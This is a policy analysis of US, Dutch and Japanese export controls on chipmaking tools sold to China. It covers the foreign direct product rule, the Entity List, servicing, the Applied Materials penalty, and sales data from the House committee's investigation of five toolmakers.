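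The foreign direct product rule reaches further, because it looks at how someone made the product as well as what is in it. There are several versions for different goods and buyers. Those that the Commerce Department created in 2022 dealt with advanced chips and supercomputers, and the December 2024 package added two for chipmaking tools. Under these, a foreign machine can qualify in any of three ways:

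- Its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it directly.
- It came from a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of American technology or software.
- It contains something, such as a chip, that came from a factory of that kind.

The last test is by far the broadest. A Taiwanese fab might use an American etching machine to make a simple controller chip, which a Japanese toolmaker then buys and installs in a new deposition machine. That chip is enough to bring the whole machine within the scope of the rule, even if the Japanese company designed and built everything else without American help.

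American equipment is so common in fabs that the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes every chip in the world has passed through at least one qualifying American tool. A foreign toolmaker must therefore treat even a single chip in its machine as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Nearly all modern chipmaking tools would meet this condition because they are full of electronics.

The department also removed the 25% threshold for some foreign tools. A tool of a covered type is subject to US export controls if it contains even one American chip from the relevant control categories and is going to a destination or buyer that the new rules cover.

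One of the two new versions of the foreign direct product rule covers most of the tools under country-wide control and applies to sales to any buyer in China. The other covers a longer list of less specialised equipment, including everything in 3B993 and 3B994, but applies only when a company with the Footnote 5 mark is involved. That company can be the buyer, an intermediary, the final user, or the customer for equipment that will include the machine.

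### The exemption for 33 countries

The exemption removes the licence requirement for most of these sales if the seller ships from one of 33 countries. These are 25 of the 27 EU members (all except Cyprus and Malta), plus Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Eligibility depends mainly on where the seller is located, so a German factory with an American owner would also qualify. However, a company with a Chinese parent can't use the exemption for tools under country-wide control or in 3B993.

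The exemption covers only the licence requirements from the new foreign direct product rules and the matching zero threshold for American chips. A Japanese machine with more than 25% controlled American content is still subject to US law under the ordinary rules, so Tokyo Electron would need a licence to sell it to a company on the Entity List.

Washington's stated reason is that the governments of these countries belong to international export control agreements, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal power to control the tools themselves. That only partly explains the list, because South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar and is a major producer of chipmaking tools but isn't on it. A separate provision excuses sellers of country-wide tools in any other country with "equivalent" controls, which means its government must list the tool and apply the same licensing policy as the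 United States. The 33 countries don't have to meet that test, so their sellers can be excused even if their governments have the power to control a tool but haven't used it.

Diplomacy probably explains more. By December 2024 Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted country-wide controls at Washington's request, and requiring US licences as well would have penalised the two governments that had cooperated most. Imposing US controls on allied suppliers still risks a political backlash. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act.

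An earlier US provision on lithography sets no minimum share of American content for immersion scanners in the class of the NXT:1980i if they are going to a fab that makes advanced logic chips, so a scanner with any controlled American part could need a US licence. But the provision doesn't apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch government listed these scanners and effectively took over the licensing decision from the US government.

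Because the largest foreign toolmakers are exempt at home, the new rules mostly affect factories elsewhere. The House committee names South Korea, Malaysia and Israel as production hubs covered by the rules, including factories there owned by American, Japanese and Dutch companies. The Commerce Department expected the whole December package, which also restricted exports of HBM, to produce only 75 more licence applications a year. That is few for an industry of this size, although some companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused.

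The exemption was still in force in early March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations (*Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*). It is a policy choice, since the department's legal theory would cover a machine from Japan as well as one from Malaysia.

### How the three sets of rules compare

The Dutch and Japanese entries on named buyers and servicing follow the House committee's account, which dates from autumn 2025.

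| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed tools | Licence for every Chinese buyer of the tools under country-wide control | Similar country-wide controls; the list also includes some tools that the US controls only by buyer | Similar country-wide controls since July 2023 |
| Named buyers | Licence for anything under US jurisdiction that goes to a company on the Entity List | Restrictions on certain ASML tools for some buyers | Restrictions on certain Tokyo Electron tools for some buyers |
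| Components | Listed parts, plus a wide range of goods that would help make chipmaking tools in China | Listed parts; no known equivalent of the wider US rule | Listed parts; no known equivalent of the wider US rule |
| Servicing | Licence for Americans to service equipment in advanced fabs | No comparable limit on all services to restricted companies | No comparable limit on all services to restricted companies |
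| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for many advanced tools; case-by-case review for some others | Government decides on individual applications | Government decides on individual applications |

The American, Dutch and Japanese governments differ most in how they restrict sales to named companies. The US Entity List can cut a company off from all American goods, even ordinary spare parts, while the Dutch and Japanese restrictions apply to specified tools. According to the House committee, no ally has matched the American restrictions on supplying all tools and services to listed companies.

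Under the American rule on components, a supplier needs a licence to send China almost any item on the US control list, not just parts for finished machines, if the item will help develop or produce chipmaking tools there. The rule also covers indirect sales, so an American company may need a licence to sell a valve to a European firm if it knows the valve will go into a pump for a Chinese toolmaker. A temporary exception, due to expire on 31 December 2026, lets Chinese factories receive certain less sensitive items to make parts for American and allied companies. Without it, the rule would also disrupt the supply chains of the Western toolmakers it is meant to protect.

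Servicing follows a similar pattern. American companies have to consider how a machine reached the customer before repairing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells suppliers to investigate if they don't know whether the original export had any licence it needed, or if someone has since modified the machine for more advanced work. They should also be suspicious of a new customer who shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or who asks for a service the supplier designed for such a company.

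The United States can also exert control through software. Many machines need a digital key to run, and the regulations treat the key like the machine it unlocks. If a fab bought a machine legally and was later added to the Entity List, the supplier would need a licence to renew the key.

A listing doesn't always stop sales, however. The December 2024 package created an exception for listed fabs that do not currently make advanced chips, and initially made one company eligible. An American supplier can sell such a fab older equipment without a licence if the equipment falls outside all four main control classes, 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994. The supplier must notify the Commerce Department 45 days in advance, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab isn't using the equipment for advanced chips. The department expected 306 advance notifications a year under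 this exception, about four times the number of extra licence applications it expected from the whole package.

### One etching machine, three sellers

Suppose three companies offer similar etching machines to a Chinese fab. Lam Research would ship from the United States, Tokyo Electron from Japan, and another American company's subsidiary from its own factory in Malaysia. All three machines fall under 3B993, the class for tools that are also widely used to make older chips, and all contain ordinary controller chips. The fab is on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation.

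1. Is the machine subject to US law? Lam's is, because it comes from the United States. The other two are foreign-made, but the chips inside them are enough, because the buyer has the Footnote 5 mark.
2. Does the seller need a US licence? Lam does. Tokyo Electron doesn't, because it ships from an exempt country, provided that controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of the machine's value. The Malaysian subsidiary does, because Malaysia is not exempt.
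3. Could the seller get one? For companies with the Footnote 5 mark, the default is case-by-case review if a foreign machine that needs no US licence can do the same job. Tokyo Electron's etcher seems to be exactly that kind of machine, so the two American-owned sellers have an argument for approval. But officials can still refuse, and the fab's entry on the list may set a stricter policy.
4. Does another government require a licence? Tokyo Electron must check whether the etcher matches an entry on Japan's list and whether Japan restricts sales to this fab. The subsidiary must check Malaysian law.

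Lam could therefore lose this order to Tokyo Electron solely because of the rules. The case-by-case policy shows that the Commerce Department anticipated the problem, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage. An application takes time even when it succeeds, and a fab trying to open a production line may prefer the supplier that can promise a delivery date.

Ownership matters more in Malaysia than in Japan. If Tokyo Electron shipped the etcher from a Malaysian subsidiary, it would need a US licence as well. But if the machine were an ion implanter in 3B994, an American-owned seller in Malaysia would need a licence, while a Japanese-owned seller there wouldn't need one to sell the same product to the same customer.

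If the fab is on the Entity List without the Footnote 5 mark, Lam still needs a licence. The foreign direct product rule for marked companies does not apply to that fab, so the Malaysian subsidiary may not need a licence for the 3B993 etcher if the etcher's American content is low enough. The subsidiary's parent could still need one to take part in the sale.

If a fab isn't on the Entity List, whether a seller needs a US licence depends on the machine's class and on what the fab makes. The table shows whether each seller needs one.

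| Seller | 3B993 etcher, fab makes only older chips | 3B993 etcher, fab makes advanced chips | Etcher under country-wide control, either kind of fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research, from the United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tokyo Electron, from Japan | No | Only if American content is above 25% | Only if American content is above 25%, but Japan has similar controls |
| American subsidiary, from Malaysia | No | Depends on American content and the parent's role | Yes |

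There is no competitive gap when an unlisted fab makes only older chips, because none of the three sellers needs a US licence for the 3B993 machine. The gap returns if the fab makes advanced chips, because the US restrictions on advanced production apply whether or not the fab is listed. CXMT is the House committee's main example of such an unlisted company.

A seller may not know which column of the table applies. Companies have asked the US government to name the fabs that make advanced chips, and the bureau says it added some of them to the Entity List partly for that reason. Suppliers have to look for signs of the others. It is an obvious warning if a fab claims to make older chips but orders equipment it would need only for advanced ones, or if a bridge or tunnel connects it to a building where advanced chips are made. If the buildings are connected, the supplier must treat both as a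 single advanced fab unless the bureau has confirmed that the site doesn't qualify as one.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a sale needs a US licence, because toolmakers don't normally publish the share of controlled American parts in each model. Two Japanese etchers with shares of 24% and 26% could look identical to a customer, but only the 26% machine would need a US licence for a sale to a listed fab. A toolmaker can also change whether a licence is needed by moving production to another country or replacing an American part with a Japanese one.

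The terms of individual licences are usually confidential. If Lam delivers an etcher to a listed fab, the delivery alone doesn't show whether officials licensed the sale or an exception applied. If Tokyo Electron delivers one, an outsider usually can't tell whether the Japanese government approved the sale or had no rule that covered it.

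## How sales and servicing have continued under the restrictions

Chinese fabs still buy many of their machines from foreign toolmakers, mostly legally. The House Select Committee on the CCP investigated the five largest toolmakers but did not look for illegal conduct, and it did not allege that any of them had violated US, Dutch or Japanese law. Each company told the committee that it complied with export controls or had procedures for doing so.

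The committee's figures often refer to "restricted" companies, meaning Chinese firms on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits American investment, plus their known affiliates. Of the three lists, only the Entity List triggers an export licence requirement, so a sale to a restricted company can be lawful.

| Route | Legal status |
|---|---|
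| Japanese and Dutch sales to buyers that only Washington restricts | Legal, if the seller has any licence its own government requires |
| Widely used tools for unlisted fabs | Legal for American suppliers if the fab makes only older chips |
| Sales to new companies that take the place of listed ones | Usually legal, but disputed as policy; illegal if the new company is a front |
| American sales to listed companies under US licences | Legal |
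| Machines from American-owned factories in Southeast Asia | Legal in many cases, though the test for a "foreign-made" machine is unclear |
| Parts, repair and service | Mostly legal for allied suppliers; Americans need a licence to serve advanced or listed fabs |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Legal for many European and Japanese parts; American suppliers usually need a licence |
| Diversion and unlicensed shipments | Illegal; one admitted case and one disputed allegation |

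### Allied sales and unlisted fabs

Tokyo Electron and ASML can often ship machines from their home countries to companies that the US government has listed but their own governments have not. One example is Pengxinwei (PXW), a fab company linked to Huawei that the Commerce Department listed in December 2022. According to the House committee, PXW was among the top 30 Chinese customers of Tokyo Electron and ASML between 2022 and 2024, but not of any of the three American toolmakers. Some of those sales may predate the listing. In 2024, the two foreign companies sold about $4.2 billion of equipment to firms that were already restricted.

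ASML forecast in October 2026 that China would provide about 20% of its sales for the year, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said new fabs there would support demand in 2027 and beyond. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both statements.

American companies can also sell widely used tools to unlisted fabs that make only older chips, but a fab can change what it makes. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several suppliers to halt some shipments to two sites belonging to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, because officials believed the sites might make advanced chips. Freifeld, who reported the order for Reuters, named Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA among the likely recipients.

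The department used "is-informed" letters, which tell a company directly that it needs a licence for certain goods and customers. Sending a letter is much quicker than writing a new rule, but officials still have to notice what the fab is doing. Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, had begun developing 7 nm chips at one site in 2025 with help from the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier, according to *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*. American suppliers may have kept delivering tools in the months before the letters arrived. The letters apply only to goods under US jurisdiction, so they would not stop most shipments from Japan or the Netherlands.

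### Companies that take a listed buyer's place

PXW has two sister companies, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which belong to the same Shenzhen government investor. The Commerce Department added them to the Entity List in December 2024, two years after PXW. During those two years, an American toolmaker needed an Entity List licence to supply PXW but not its sister companies, although it would still have needed a licence to supply them if it knew they were making advanced chips. All five toolmakers sold to both sister companies.

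The House committee found a pattern in Lam Research's accounts that could reflect this kind of substitution. Between its 2023 and 2024 financial years, Lam's sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million. The committee says that sales to other companies, which the government restricted later, rose by about $2 billion.

| Lam Research's China revenue | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
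| From companies already restricted at the time of sale | 29% | 7% |
| From all companies restricted by February 2025 | 39% | 59% |
| Difference: companies restricted only after the sale | 10% | 52% |

The last row, calculated by subtraction, suggests that the committee's $2 billion figure is too low. The committee's figure is the increase in the middle row, from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, but that row also includes sales to companies that were already restricted. Those sales fell by $900 million, so sales to the companies restricted later must have risen by roughly $2.9 billion.

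The committee says only that Lam "may have" redirected sales from listed customers to unlisted ones. Its data show how much Lam sold to each group, but not whether any order moved from one customer to another or why Lam's managers accepted it. To establish redirection, the committee would need evidence such as a machine that Lam built for a listed fab and then delivered to an unlisted one.

At least part of the shift has other explanations. The increase was about three times the decrease, so most of the new sales can't have replaced lost ones. New fabs need to buy a full set of machines whether or not another company has been cut off. Some toolmakers also told the committee that customers outside China spent less in 2023, which left room to ship Chinese orders waiting since 2021 and 2022. Lam also had an unusual year in 2023. Sales to companies already restricted made up 7.5% of its worldwide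 revenue that year and about 3% the next, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

Tokyo Electron's China sales shifted in the same direction. The share of its China revenue from companies already restricted fell from 24.6% to 21.3%, while the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 47.2% to 51.3%. Tokyo Electron mostly didn't need US licences for these customers, so US rules gave it little reason to redirect sales. The shift probably happened because newer companies were building fabs. The change at Lam was much larger, though, and the controls are a plausible reason for the difference.

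The House Select Committee on the CCP had trouble getting Lam's figures. Its *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025) publicly criticised the company in February 2025 for missing agreed deadlines. The committee's later report credits all five toolmakers with cooperating and does not suggest that Lam's sales to the newer companies broke the law.

### The Affiliates Rule

A listed company can also buy through an unlisted subsidiary. When the Commerce Department listed SMIC in 2020, it named several SMIC subsidiaries but left out other affiliates. Applied Materials kept shipping to some of the unlisted affiliates, according to the *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS did not charge the company over those shipments.

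The Affiliates Rule would close most of this gap by extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed firms. It counts indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of different listed owners (BIS 2025). Kharon, which researches sanctions risks, gives an example in which one listed company owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%. Their stakes total 50%, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule also covers D, even though the two listed companies' combined economic stake in D is only 25%.

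The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a listed company with a 49% stake could run a business without triggering it, although suppliers would have to investigate the stake as a warning sign. The restrictions also pass only from owner to subsidiary. PXW doesn't own SwaySure or Pengxinxu, so its listing would not have extended to them under this rule. The House committee would prefer a lower threshold that automatically covers any subsidiary or affiliate of a listed Chinese fab.

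The rule was still suspended in early December 2026. The original one-year pause came out of trade talks with China. Days before it expired, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal. Whether the rule returns in January may therefore depend more on those talks than on how Chinese chipmakers behave.

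During the suspension, a supplier can still break the law by selling to a front or shell company buying for a listed firm. BIS also tells suppliers that know they are dealing with an affiliate of a listed firm to check that the goods won't end up with that firm.

### Licences for SMIC

American toolmakers can sell directly to a listed company if the Commerce Department gives them a licence, as it often did for SMIC. Under the company's 2020 listing, officials presumed they would deny licences only for the few tools needed solely for the most advanced chips, and considered all other applications case by case.

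The House committee obtained figures for two toolmakers, which it doesn't name, covering applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates.

| Result | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

Officials approved 56% of the first company's applications and 59% of the second's. Among the applications they either approved or denied, the approval rates were 83% and 89%. The overall rates are lower because officials sent back many applications or had not yet decided them. A long wait can be as damaging as a refusal for a company trying to keep a customer.

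The figures don't show how much equipment SMIC received, because they don't identify the items licensed and one application can cover many machines or several SMIC affiliates. The committee thinks the approved items may have been for older chips and were very likely not advanced tools. If so, the department was applying its policy as written. The committee objects to the policy itself, because a chipmaker with a steady supply of ordinary equipment can devote its scarcer machines to advanced production.

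### Applied Materials and South Korea

Applied Materials made ion implanters for SMIC at Gloucester, Massachusetts, and had normally exported them without a licence. On 25 September 2020, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring licences for much of its equipment. Applied Materials applied for them but found the wait difficult, so it also sped up a plan to finish the machines in South Korea.

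According to BIS's order, the "dual-build" process worked as follows:

1. Workers in Gloucester partly built the main modules of an ion implanter after SMIC ordered it.
2. Applied Materials sent the modules to its South Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
3. Workers in South Korea assembled and tested most of the modules. One type of module simply sat in storage there.
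4. The subsidiary shipped the equipment to SMIC in China, which also received an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit from Singapore.

Applied Materials' trade compliance staff believed that this work "substantially transformed" the equipment and made it South Korean. Officials use that test in customs law to decide where imported goods come from, but it doesn't appear in the US export regulations. BIS concluded that the equipment had remained American because production began in Massachusetts and almost every part came from there. The company therefore needed a licence to send it on to SMIC, and it had none.

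Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million. The penalty was twice the value of the equipment, the maximum the law allows, and the second-highest in the bureau's history, according to BIS (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* mistakenly calls it a record. The order lists 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth $118.5 million, and two attempted shipments worth $3.9 million each, one of them in November 2020. Freifeld and Ward, writing for Reuters, are slightly off in describing 56 illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022.

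The order describes a mistaken legal theory that Applied Materials had strong commercial reasons to adopt. In January 2021, a managing director at the subsidiary that made the implanters wrote that SMIC "has several of our competitors knocking on their door". Applied Materials stood to lose $112–150 million a year in implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. The penalty was only about a quarter of that larger sum, but the other terms may be a stronger deterrent. The company must complete two audits of its export compliance, and the government can bar it from exporting for three years if it fails to complete them or pay the penalty. The employees and executives responsible have left the company. Applied Materials also said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their related investigations.

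The settlement came after the House committee's report, which had alleged no violation by Applied Materials or anyone else. The committee had not investigated compliance, so the lack of allegations is consistent with the settlement and is not evidence that the toolmakers complied.

### Factories in Southeast Asia

American toolmakers have also moved some production abroad for ordinary business reasons. In 2025 China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking tools from Singapore, 17% more than in 2024, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double its 2024 figure. Direct imports from the United States fell by 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. These figures come from Chinese customs data reported in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

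Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the rise came mainly from American companies expanding in the region to serve customers outside the United States. Lam Research is building capacity in Malaysia because its American factories can't meet demand, while Applied Materials and KLA make equipment in Singapore. The three companies' combined revenue from China was nearly $19 billion in their 2025 financial years, compared with $2 billion of direct US shipments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because company revenue also includes service and the customs data record where a shipment came from, not who made it.

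None of this is evidence of evasion. US rules still cover many machines built in Malaysia, but sales of less sensitive equipment can fall outside US jurisdiction if the machine is actually foreign-made and contains little enough controlled American content.

The Applied Materials case makes that condition harder to judge. The company's machines were clearly American by the bureau's reasoning, because workers had started building them in Massachusetts and finished them with parts from there. A machine assembled entirely in Malaysia from American and Asian parts is harder to classify, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff complains that the bureau offered no clear standard for doing so.

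### Parts, repair and service

The United States banned unlicensed American support for advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands did not impose a comparable ban. ASML, which has the largest stake in servicing, highlighted seven repair centres in its 2024 annual report, including one in Beijing. The House committee cites news reports that it was upgrading the Beijing centre in 2025.

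In 2023 and 2024 ASML also applied several times for US licences to send items to its own repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two of the chipmakers linked to Huawei. Neither chipmaker was on the Entity List until December 2024, so ASML probably applied because it thought they might count as advanced fabs. When the committee reviewed the applications, officials had not approved, denied or returned any of them.

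The committee concludes that ASML was trying to use its US subsidiaries to meet these customers' full maintenance needs. That may be right, but a company that wants to send American parts to these customers must apply for a licence anyway. The fabs may still have been serviced while the applications were undecided, because ASML sends most of its exports from the Netherlands, where it usually doesn't need US permission.

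Whether allied companies should stop this work is disputed, partly because nobody knows what would happen to the machines if they did. Fouquet says that ASML can track a machine's condition accurately only while it does the maintenance. He expects that if ASML left, another company would immediately take over the work under a different brand and the fabs would keep running, according to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. He said this had already happened with some other toolmakers' equipment.

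ASML earns money from servicing, so Fouquet has an interest in the answer, but YMTC's experience provides some evidence for this view. American companies withdrew support from YMTC's advanced lines in 2022, and by early 2026 it was starting one of its largest expansions, Nikkei Asia reports. But YMTC could still turn to Japanese and Dutch suppliers. A fab that lost all of them would be in a much worse position, particularly if it needed replacement optics for a lithography machine.

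@lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer who estimates that China has about 350 advanced scanners, also opposes a service ban, on security grounds. The engineer values the machines at more than $25 billion and argues that ASML's departure would let a Chinese toolmaker take them over, study every part and collect operating data that even the fabs can't see now. Those data would help it design its own machines. This seems a serious risk, though it is unclear how much faster Chinese engineers would progress, since they can't learn how to manufacture a machine's lenses just by having the machine.

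The House committee partly accepts the concern. It wants allied governments to restrict servicing for advanced fabs, but would let officials license work that protects the integrity of controlled equipment, such as some lithography machines. If the allies refuse, it suggests using an existing US ban on servicing illegally exported equipment. The bureau would announce that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired tools illegally, and foreign engineers would then need a US licence to service those tools.

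Fabs can do some repairs without a supplier's help. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. Moving an American part to a listed fab can require a US licence, but the original supplier may never find out about the move.

### Components for Chinese toolmakers

Some foreign companies supply the Chinese toolmakers that hope to replace imported machines. American firms need a licence to send these toolmakers most controlled parts, while Japan and the Netherlands are not known to have a rule as broad. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese companies can provide many of the parts that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can't get from the United States. Those sales are generally legal if the part is not on the exporting country's control list and falls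 outside US jurisdiction.

The potential market is growing quickly. NAURA's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first nine months of 2025, and AMEC's annual revenue grew more than fivefold between 2020 and 2025. Alex Rubin, a former CIA analyst, compares these companies to the maker of China's C919 airliner, which uses American and European parts to build a rival to Boeing and Airbus planes.

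How much Chinese toolmakers need foreign components is less certain. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that there are Chinese versions of every foreign tool, material and component one could think of, though they may be less durable or reliable. A Chinese version could be good enough for a simple valve, but clearly isn't yet for the optics in an advanced scanner.

### Diversion

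A buyer can legally purchase a machine and then illegally pass it to a company that would have needed a licence. The House committee documents no such case, but to prevent one it recommends that toolmakers sell only to the final user, inspect fabs regularly and, where appropriate, fit machines with technology that reports their location. A supplier with engineers on site already has some chance of noticing that a machine has moved, which is also relevant to the argument over servicing.

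The Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell EUV machines to China. But in June 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had raised concerns with ASML that one of its most advanced machines might have reached the country (Chen, 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). ASML said this was impossible (TechSpot, 2026, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*). A suspicion reported through anonymous sources is weak evidence that a machine arrived. Even if one did, a Chinese fab would struggle to run it for long without ASML's parts and engineers.

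## How much foreign suppliers have sold, and whether they replaced American sales

Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Tokyo Electron's and ASML's sales to restricted companies grew even faster. The committee blames rules that hold back only American firms, but foreign suppliers replacing American sales probably account for only a small part of the growth. Most of it seems to have come from machines that no American company makes, new Chinese fabs, early purchases and existing customers that the US government added to a list.

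### What the committee counted

The investigation took 11 months, and the committee published its report in October 2025. The five toolmakers gave the committee revenue figures for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and the first part of 2025. Those years don't cover exactly the same months, and one company used calendar years instead. The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates so that exchange-rate changes wouldn't affect the trends. It assumed the companies' figures were accurate.

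It counted sales to restricted companies in two ways. The narrow count includes only sales to companies that were already on one of the three US lists at the time. The wide count includes all sales to companies on a list by February 2025, even sales made before the company was listed. Applied Materials instead supplied figures for its sales to companies on the lists as of November 2024, excluding their affiliates. The narrow count for American firms therefore probably includes some sales that Applied made before the buyer was listed and omits some that it made to affiliates.

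China's share of the five companies' revenue rose from about 25% in 2022 to 39% in 2024. Their sales in China rose by about $15 billion while their total revenue grew only slightly, so sales everywhere else must have fallen by roughly $9 billion.

The committee's percentages are enough to estimate how much each group of companies sold in China. For example, Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion of sales to already restricted buyers made up 21.3% of its China revenue, so that revenue must have been about $5.8 billion. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024 and 36% of ASML's, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025).

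| 2024 | Sales in China (estimated) | Sales to buyers already restricted | Restricted share of China sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | About $21 billion | $786 million | About 4% |
| ASML | About $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion | About 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | About $5.8 billion | $1.23 billion | 21% |

The three American companies together sold more in China than ASML and Tokyo Electron did. The two groups differed mainly in how much they sold to companies that were already restricted.

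Between 2022 and 2024, American sales to already restricted companies fell by 56%, from about $1.8 billion to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled, to $4.2 billion. The House committee gives the 56% fall in its main text, but says in a footnote that these American sales grew by 16% over the two years. The main text is probably right, because the committee also reports there a matching fall in these sales as a share of revenue, from 3.4% to 1.5%.

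Under the wide count, Lam and KLA made 20% of their 2024 worldwide revenue from companies that were restricted by February 2025, and ASML and Tokyo Electron made 19%. Under the narrow count, the figures are 2% and 9%. The two pairs therefore depended about equally on the same kind of customer, but nearly all of Lam's and KLA's sales came before those customers were restricted. This suggests that a listing limits what American suppliers sell, but it doesn't show that foreign suppliers got the orders instead.

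### Four explanations for the increase

Foreign sales to restricted companies could have risen for at least four reasons, each of which would produce a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Backfill | Foreign sales rise in products that American firms also make, while American sales to the same fabs fall |
| Stockpiling | Sales jump before new controls and drop afterwards |
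| New Chinese fabs | American and foreign suppliers both sell more, across most kinds of machine |
| Newly listed customers | Foreign sales to restricted companies jump when the US government lists a fab, even if the fab orders nothing extra |

A foreign supplier's sales to newly listed customers are easy to mistake for backfill. Suppose an American supplier and a foreign supplier both sell to three Chinese fabs. The US government lists Fab A before the first year and Fab B at the start of the second, and never lists Fab C, which is expanding. The figures are in millions of dollars.

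| Buyer | American supplier, year 1 | American supplier, year 2 | Foreign supplier, year 1 | Foreign supplier, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab A, listed in both years | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Fab B, listed in year 2 only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 35 |
| Fab C, never listed | 50 | 110 | 30 | 40 |
| **All sales** | **100** | **120** | **80** | **100** |
| **Sales to fabs listed at the time** | **20** | **10** | **20** | **60** |

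The American supplier's sales to listed fabs fall by half, but its total sales in China rise by a fifth because Fab C buys so much more. The foreign supplier's sales to listed fabs triple, but $30 million of that $40 million increase is existing sales to Fab B, which now counts as a listed buyer. Its sales to Fabs A and B together rise by only $10 million from the first year, while the American supplier's fall by $40 million. The fabs must have replaced the other $30 million of equipment with Chinese machines or done without it.

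The real figures have the same problem. The Commerce Department listed YMTC and Pengxinwei in December 2022, so sales to them add little to the narrow count for 2022 but are fully included in the count for 2024. The House committee doesn't publish sales by customer, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

Its percentages allow a rough estimate. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to already restricted companies more than tripled, but those sales rose by only half as a share of the two companies' China revenue, so their total China revenue must have more than doubled. If restricted companies had kept the same share of that revenue, they would have bought about $2.8 billion of equipment in 2024 instead of $4.2 billion. The difference of about $1.4 billion would include backfill, sales to newly listed customers and any other shift towards restricted buyers. The estimate would miss any backfill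 that was part of the general growth, such as sales to advanced fabs that weren't on any list.

### ASML's sales

ASML accounted for about 70% of the two companies' sales to already restricted buyers in 2024. Hardly any of those sales can have replaced American ones, because no American company makes a comparable lithography machine. Any exceptions would be in ASML's smaller product lines, which made up 165 of the 583 machines it sold worldwide that year.

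Chinese buyers took a rapidly growing share of ASML's lithography machines, measured by the number of machines sold.

| China's share of ASML's unit sales | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The House committee's figures imply that China received almost 250 of the 418 lithography systems that ASML sold in 2024. They matter more for the committee's security argument than for whether foreign suppliers replaced American sales. American companies may have gained from some of ASML's sales, because a fab that installs another scanner also needs more etching and deposition tools.

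### Tokyo Electron's sales

That leaves Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion, equal to a little over 2% of the three American companies' worldwide revenue in 2024. Some of it was for coater/developers, a market where Applied Materials and Lam don't compete, and some came from fabs that would have chosen Tokyo Electron anyway, so its backfill to restricted buyers that year was probably well below $1.23 billion.

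Total backfill could still be larger than Tokyo Electron's part of it. The narrow count leaves out advanced fabs that weren't on any of the three lists, even though US rules could also block American sales to them. The Pentagon added CXMT to its list, for example, only in January 2025. The committee also collected no data from other Japanese suppliers, such as Screen Holdings, which makes cleaning tools, and Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition tools. On the other hand, the count includes buyers that were only on the Pentagon or Treasury list, and American firms could still have sold to them.

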